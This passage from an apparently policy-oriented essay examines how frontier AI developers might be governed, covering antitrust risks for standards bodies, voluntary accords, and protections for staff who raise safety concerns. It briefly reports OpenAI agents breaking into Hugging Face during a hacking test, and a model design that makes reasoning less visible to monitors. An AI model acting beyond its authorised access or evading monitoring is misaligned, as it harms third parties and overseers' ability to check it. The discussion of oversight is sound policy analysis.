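Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's parent company and Hardin's employer settled, but ASME went to trial, and a jury awarded $3.3 million in damages before the tripling that antitrust law provides. The Supreme Court held ASME liable, six to three, because its volunteers had appeared to speak with its authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The majority reasoned that the threat of damages would encourage ASME to supervise its volunteers more carefully, since it was best placed to stop them.

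The scheme depended on one person being able to ask a question for a company and influence the answer for a safety body. James's partial recusal did little to help Hydrolevel, because he could still affect the wording of the reply. The planned Authority could easily create similar opportunities. For example, an engineer on loan from OpenAI might help interpret a rule on deception tests in a way that made a rival's model fail. If she did so to help her employer, the Authority might have to pay, even if its board knew nothing about it.

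Companies can also distort a standard without hiding anything. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit (the tubing that protects wires in buildings) recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote an American fire safety code and vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic conduit. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that this was not ordinary political lobbying, which is exempt from antitrust liability.

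Federal supervision would have given the AI companies some legal protection. In 1963 the Supreme Court found that the New York Stock Exchange had broken antitrust law by ordering its members to cut their telephone lines to a Dallas dealer without telling him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions, largely because the SEC did have the power to supervise them. A standards body without a government supervisor can't rely on this protection, so the failure of the draft executive order increased the Authority's legal risk and also weakened it.

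Congress reduced the risk for standards bodies in 2004. A body that notifies the government of its work can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, it must be open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures, seek consensus and hear appeals. The law does not protect the companies that take part. If the Authority wanted this benefit, it could not let three companies write its standards in private, so it would have to meet some of Gomez's demands.

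The Authority would also be wise to let permanent staff without ties to any developer decide on particular models, and to publish each interpretation with its drafters' names. These precautions would slow the Authority down a little, but they would help an honest body defend itself if a rival accused it of bias.

### The White House Accord and the Dumfries House Principles

While the Authority was still a plan, several of the same companies backed two other texts. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The White House released the text, but it is less clear how much of it the companies wrote. The Associated Press said the companies had agreed to "self-police". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it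 is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reports that around 60 people attended. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes transatlantic relations, then held confidential discussions with the participants and published ten principles on 4 December. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped to develop them. Academics, officials and civil society groups also took part.

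Reports conflict on whether the companies signed. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) refers to "signatories", while LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies "have agreed on" the text. According to Freedom Bunker, none formally signed, and royal sources told the news agency PA that helping with the draft and attending the launch showed voluntary support. Freedom Bunker's account is the most specific, and it could explain the other two. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes the drafting in detail but mentions no signatures.

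| | White House Accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | Released by the White House; the companies' part is unclear | The Ditchley Foundation, in confidential talks with companies and others |
| How companies showed support | Six signed | They helped with the draft and attended the launch; probably none signed |
| What it asks of them | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Ten broad principles with practical implications |
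| What happens on breach | No legal penalty | No penalty and no duty to report |

The Accord covers less than the Dumfries House Principles, but outsiders can more easily check whether a company is following it. A journalist can ask a company who its auditor is and whether the board committee has met. Several of the Principles contain no commitment that a company could break. One calls AI "an essential engine of human progress", an opinion that most AI companies already hold.

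Some of the detailed provisions are more demanding than the principles. Under these, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about their health, education, security or treatment by the courts. Humans should make any decision to kill or convict someone, and they must do more than approve the machine's answer. According to a line quoted in The National, developers and the organisations that deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A lawyer for someone injured by an AI system might quote that line against a company that helped write it, although the line would not by itself create a legal duty.

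The text also supports red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems, but leaves them to international agreement. The companies could therefore support the red lines without promising to observe any of them before governments act.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and head of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, approved of the principles. But he also told the BBC that, as the cyberattacks of recent months had shown, companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens. Thesis9 makes the best case for the principles, arguing that campaigners and politicians can use them to embarrass a company that later ignores them. That works for a product the public can see, such as a chatbot that manipulates children, but less well for a safety test that a company skipped before release, because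 outsiders may never hear about it.

Hassabis had by then stepped down from running Google's AI work but remained chairman of Google DeepMind. At the launch he said the principles raised questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone". Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wanted to go further and use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement, which leaders would ratify at a summit in Manchester in November 2027.

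### Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia's plan of November 2026 was for a statutory regulator, which gets its powers from an act of parliament. Such a regulator could set rules without the companies' agreement, and a developer could not avoid them by declining to join. If the law allowed it, the regulator could also demand test results and fine companies that withheld them. Elected politicians would decide the extent of its powers, and voters could hold them responsible if the rules failed.

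Hassabis's argument about money also applies to a public regulator, which would need computing power and would have to compete with AI companies for staff. But a government can charge an industry for its own regulation without letting it choose the regulators. Australia already pays for much of its financial supervision through levies on banks, insurers and other firms.

Geography is a greater difficulty, because most of the companies building frontier models are American. An Australian regulator could restrict what they sell in Australia but could do little about how they train a model in Texas. A developer might also decide that a market of about 28 million people was not worth a long dispute. Australia would have more influence if larger markets adopted similar rules or accepted its test results.

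An Australian regulator would still need advice from developers' engineers, but it would not have to give their employers a vote on the rules.

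## Giving AI developers' staff a role of their own

AI developers' engineers can give a regulator much more useful advice if they feel free to disagree with their employers. Staff here means employees other than the executives who speak for the company. They have the company's knowledge and often own stock in it, but most of them don't decide when it releases a model, and some think it is moving too fast.

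Staff in older industries sometimes had similar doubts but kept them private. V. K. Rowe of Dow, for example, expressed his about vinyl chloride in a confidential letter. AI developers' staff have begun to speak publicly, and some campaigners and academics want to give them a formal role.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It initially had 1,134 signatures, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A day later, Nolan (2026) put the number above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

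The signatories warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can learn to understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't specify the tools, which might include a reliable way to check how much computing power a rival is using, or a test result that would trigger a delay for everyone.

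Many of the signatories held senior positions. Of the first 20 people listed, 12 had titles such as chief scientist, vice president or co-founder, and one was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. According to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026), OpenAI wrote on X that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

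This support probably made the request harder for Washington to ignore. But it makes the statement poor evidence of what staff would say if they disagreed with their employers. An Anthropic engineer took little risk by signing something her chief executive had signed, and the signatories asked nothing of the companies.

The signatories also disagreed with one another, as 76 of them showed in personal comments on the statement's website. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* picks out several of the more sceptical ones:

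- Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.
- John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

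Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order "to survive". The signatories agreed that the world should be able to slow AI down, but they did not agree on whether it should.

Schulman thought the statement helped create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An engineer who worries privately may assume her colleagues aren't worried. Publishing the list was useful regardless of what the government did, because she could then see that more than a thousand of them wanted a way to slow down, and they could see that she did too.

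The statement's effect on policy is harder to trace. In September three state legislators asked developers to set up a joint "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. But the legislators were responding to new reports about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking abilities. The legislators might well have acted without the statement. The White House had meanwhile left the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI to the companies, which suggests little interest in leading an international effort.

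A company can also endorse such a statement while lobbying for a law that would make a slowdown harder to impose. In 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has criticised the draft in detail. He says it would let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary proved to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk, and that each order would expire after 45 days.

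Wiblin conceded that Anthropic had reason to fear giving a hostile administration more discretion, and the company has promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws. But he urged Anthropic's staff to object to the bill. Whether they do is a better test of their independence than whether they signed a statement their employer supported.

### One resignation and three dismissals

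Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026), he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but had convinced themselves that they had to stay in the race because a less careful rival would continue anyway.

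*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was right. ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) quotes his post, in which he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Hubinger wrote this while still working there, so at least one senior employee felt able to contradict the company's more reassuring messages.

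Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies. Some people on X suspected a publicity campaign for stricter regulation, though ASCII.jp found no independent evidence of one.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. An inspector looking for broken rules could not have confirmed or refuted this, because he was objecting to the company's strategy.

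On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's staff spent six days working in OpenAI's offices, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, a Free Press Journal article that relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

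The two sides disagree about the reasons:

| Who | Account of the dismissals |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and the breach went beyond what they described in their open letter. It had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. |
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that it objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. |
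| Balesni | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking its intellectual property. |

OpenAI's statement of 9 October appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, and the researchers' posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing a later Wall Street Journal report, reports that the investigation began after a September article described the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. The design was said to make the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages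 on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Wiblin thinks OpenAI's original explanations were probably a pretext, because it gave each person a different weak reason in meetings held at the same time. This is suspicious but not conclusive. OpenAI is entitled to protect its designs, and it may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing them. It also accepted part of what the researchers' letter asked for. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they urged the company to let in outside monitors and keep advanced models monitorable. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed that the whole industry needed to commit to keeping models monitorable.

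But OpenAI carried out the investigation, held the evidence and chose the penalty. An independent arbitrator could have read the messages in confidence and told the remaining staff whether the dismissal was justified. Without such a review, employees have to guess which conversations with outsiders could cost them their jobs. The company had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

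### Shares, secrets and selection

Owning shares in their company can discourage staff from speaking out even if nobody threatens them. If an engineer owns $2 million in shares and a safety delay cuts her company's value by a tenth, she loses $200,000 on paper. Unvested shares also make resigning expensive. Once her shares vest, she may find it easier to speak out because she can afford to lose her job, but she still profits if the company grows.

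Confidentiality terms allow staff to give a general warning but often stop them from sharing the evidence for it. The public then has to decide whether to believe them, much as the ACGIH committee had to take a company doctor's word over the telephone.

People who think nobody should build advanced AI are unlikely to apply for these jobs, and those who come to think so may leave, as Coxon did. The remaining staff are therefore likely to be more comfortable with their employer's plans than outside experts with the same knowledge. But people may also join because they expect AI to transform the world very soon, and so overestimate how fast it will advance. A warning that a company's product may soon be dangerously powerful can also sound like advertising, which may be why Coxon insisted that his was not "a marketing stunt".

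Staff do have one unusual source of power. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that AI researchers can stand up to their employers because they are few and losing them could be fatal to a company. Wiblin adds that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys". This power may not last. If companies automate AI research, as the July statement predicts, they will need fewer researchers and have less reason to listen to them. Staff who want a formal role would be wise to secure it before that happens.

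### Protected reporting to outside bodies

The best-known demand for such protection came in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the signatories of 2026, they wanted their employers to change. Weeks before the letter appeared, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused.

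Their letter made four demands, some of which companies and lawmakers have since met:

| Demand | Progress since |
|---|---|
| Companies should not forbid criticism about risks or use vested shares to punish it | OpenAI had released most former staff from such promises shortly before the letter. California now bars contracts that stop some staff from reporting to officials. |
| Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but not one that leads to an independent expert body. |
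| Companies should let staff raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets | This depends on the company, as the cases of Hubinger and Balesni suggest. |
| Companies should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information after other routes have failed | California's law does not cover this. EU law does in some circumstances. |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which officials can check. Staff can help officials find out whether a company's published account is untrue.

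The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

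Korbak's case shows that an employee's legal protection may depend on whom they tell. His months of internal warnings might count as protected reports if a court accepted that losing the ability to monitor AI agents poses a catastrophic risk. His conversations with METR probably would not, because METR is a private nonprofit. Yet METR's staff would probably understand a technical warning much sooner than a lawyer in the attorney general's office.

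Lawmakers could close this gap by letting the state approve expert organisations to receive reports. Companies would reasonably object that every extra recipient makes leaks more likely, since a model's design may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. But the state could require those organisations to keep the reports confidential and penalise them for leaks.

The EU's whistleblower rules go further. Since August 2026 they have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they apply to contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can also protect someone who goes public after officials fail to act in time, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. This protection is close to the letter's fourth demand, though it will probably help engineers in Europe more than those in the United States. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI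 workers throughout the United States.

None of these laws would have done much for Coxon, who did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. Staff who think their company's whole strategy is too dangerous need some influence over the strategy.

### Elected representatives and board seats

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants to give staff influence through company boards. She argues that AI is so open-ended that companies must keep discussing its ethics as they build it, and that workers need enough votes to affect the outcome. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a study of a decade of protests by AI workers, offers some support. It finds wide agreement that companies should reduce harm but much less on how to decide what counts as harm, and attributes some of the protests to this lack of agreement.

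Ferreras chairs the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, set up by the Spanish government, which has turned the idea into a detailed plan for companies of all kinds. The committee's *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026) proposes that workers elect a third of the board in companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. These directors would have the same legal duties and access to information as the others. On a board of ten, five staff directors voting together could block the release of a model, but they would need the vote of one of the shareholders' directors to pass a proposal of their own.

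The committee also wants works councils, which represent employees in many European companies, to have a veto over the AI that employers introduce. That would help people who have to use AI in their jobs, such as call-centre staff, but it would not by itself give an AI developer's researchers a say over which models the company trains.

Supporters of board seats met at the Palace of Westminster on 20 November 2026. The programme in Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026) lists 100 places for policymakers, developers' staff, trade unionists and academics. Institutes at Oxford and Harvard convened the event. It was due to end with a public pledge at a session with Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, but a pledge cannot oblige a company to give its staff seats. Ferreras co-founded Democratic Intelligence, which coordinated the conference, and Díaz's ministry had commissioned the report by Ferreras's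 committee. The event therefore shows that the idea has influential supporters, but it is not an independent assessment.

The evidence from Germany, where workers have long elected directors, is about investment rather than safety. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* cites research showing that worker directors lead companies to invest more in capital assets, and presents this as a remedy for short-term thinking. That may be good for a carmaker, but at an AI developer, more capital investment would largely mean more chips and data centres, which could speed up the race that Coxon wanted to slow.

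Staff may also side with their executives. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board's legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and he was reinstated within days. Staff had planned to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. Whatever their reasons, representatives elected by those employees that week would have been unlikely to restrain him.

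Supporters could reply that people sign petitions in view of their colleagues but would elect directors by secret ballot and in calmer times. A company could also give its staff a narrower power, such as letting safety researchers elect one director with the right to see all test results and to delay a release for 30 days while the full board reconsidered. Executives would then find it harder to keep bad results from the board, though staff still would not run the company.

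### Standards work in a personal capacity

Staff could also help write safety standards as individuals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules that let computers exchange data, has worked this way since the 1980s. Anyone can take part, and participants speak for themselves even if their employers pay for their time and travel.

IETF working groups settle technical questions by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. The chair judges whether the group has properly considered each objection, not how many people share it. By the IETF's own guidance, five people with a sound, unanswered objection can prevent consensus among a hundred. Packing a meeting, as the makers of steel conduit did in 1980, is therefore less useful to a company. Participants must also disclose any relevant patents they know about that belong to them or their employers. A committee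 of volunteers drawn at random chooses most of the leaders, and no more than two of its ten voting members can come from the same company.

These rules reduce a company's control, but they cannot remove an engineer's incentive to favor her employer. The IETF has another safeguard that AI safety lacks. Two companies can each build software from a draft standard and see whether the programs work together, so a bad standard often fails quickly and visibly. In AI safety, however, a weak test for deception may seem to work until a model deceives someone.

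An AI version would also need employers to let their staff talk to competitors. Before his dismissal, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni worked across companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Whatever OpenAI found in its investigation, other engineers may now hesitate to do similar work. Companies could reassure them by agreeing in advance which topics staff may discuss, and by having someone outside the company settle disputes about what they shared.

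### Secondment to public institutes

Developers could lend staff to a public body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, for a year or two. That body would gain people who had recently trained frontier models, much as the nuclear industry's inspectorate benefits from borrowed engineers. An engineer who spends two years testing several companies' models may also return with a clearer view of her employer's weaknesses.

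But a seconded employee expects to return to her employer, so she may harm her career by exposing a serious flaw in its model. If she exposes one in a rival's model, the rival will suspect her motives. She may also learn the rival's secrets. An institute could reduce these problems by assigning her only to general research and test design, although test design can favour a company too. It could also pay her salary and ask her employer to guarantee her job.

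American law makes borrowing developers' staff harder. The main federal scheme for borrowing outside staff covers universities, state governments and nonprofits, but not ordinary companies. A criminal statute also bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's, unless they obtain a waiver. Without one, an engineer on loan from a frontier developer would be barred from much of the work they know best. Hiring people permanently avoids divided loyalty if they sell their shares. The British institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it has to compete with those companies' salaries.

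Experts also move from advisory work to AI developers. The contributors to *Trust but Verify* included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who is now at OpenAI. The report discloses both moves. It lists another adviser, Dawn Song, only under the University of California, Berkeley, although she had signed the July statement as a vice president at Meta. She may have left Meta by November, or advised in her university role. Either way, readers could not tell from the list that she had recently worked for a developer.

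Outside experts can also go into the companies, as METR's did for six days at OpenAI. They have no job at the company to protect, but they depend on it for access and on its staff to show them where to look. If employees fear losing their jobs for being too helpful, the experts will learn much less.

### A professional body with a code and sanctions

Doctors and lawyers can refuse an employer's order by pointing to rules that bind them personally, and a professional body can end their careers if they break those rules. AI researchers have no equivalent. Many belong to the Association for Computing Machinery. Under its code of ethics, members should report signs of danger and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. The association can expel a member who breaks the code, but people can train AI models without being members.

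A professional body could have real power if the law required a licence for certain jobs, such as certifying that a frontier model had passed its safety tests. An executive who wanted to release a model early would then have to find a licensed person willing to risk their own career by signing the certificate. American states license engineers in this way, but most exempt engineers who work on their employer's products. If the law gave AI developers no such exemption, they would probably warn of delays and shortages of qualified staff. A licensing requirement could also keep out talented newcomers, especially if established companies influenced the examination.

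A deeper difficulty is that a profession needs some agreement about what good practice is before it can punish violations. The comments on the July statement suggest that AI researchers disagree even about whether to slow down. But they could probably agree on a short list of duties, such as not falsifying test results and not hiding a known failure from the people who decide on a release. A code could start with those duties and leave the pace of development to governments.

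Professional bodies can also defend members against their employers. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California dismissed three engineers who had taken their worries about its automatic train controls to a board member. That October a control failure sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont station, injuring several people. The engineers sued, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers told the court that an engineer's contract should include a duty to protect public safety. The engineers had weakened their position by at first denying their involvement to their managers. They settled for a total of $75,000, and the court never ruled on the institute's argument.
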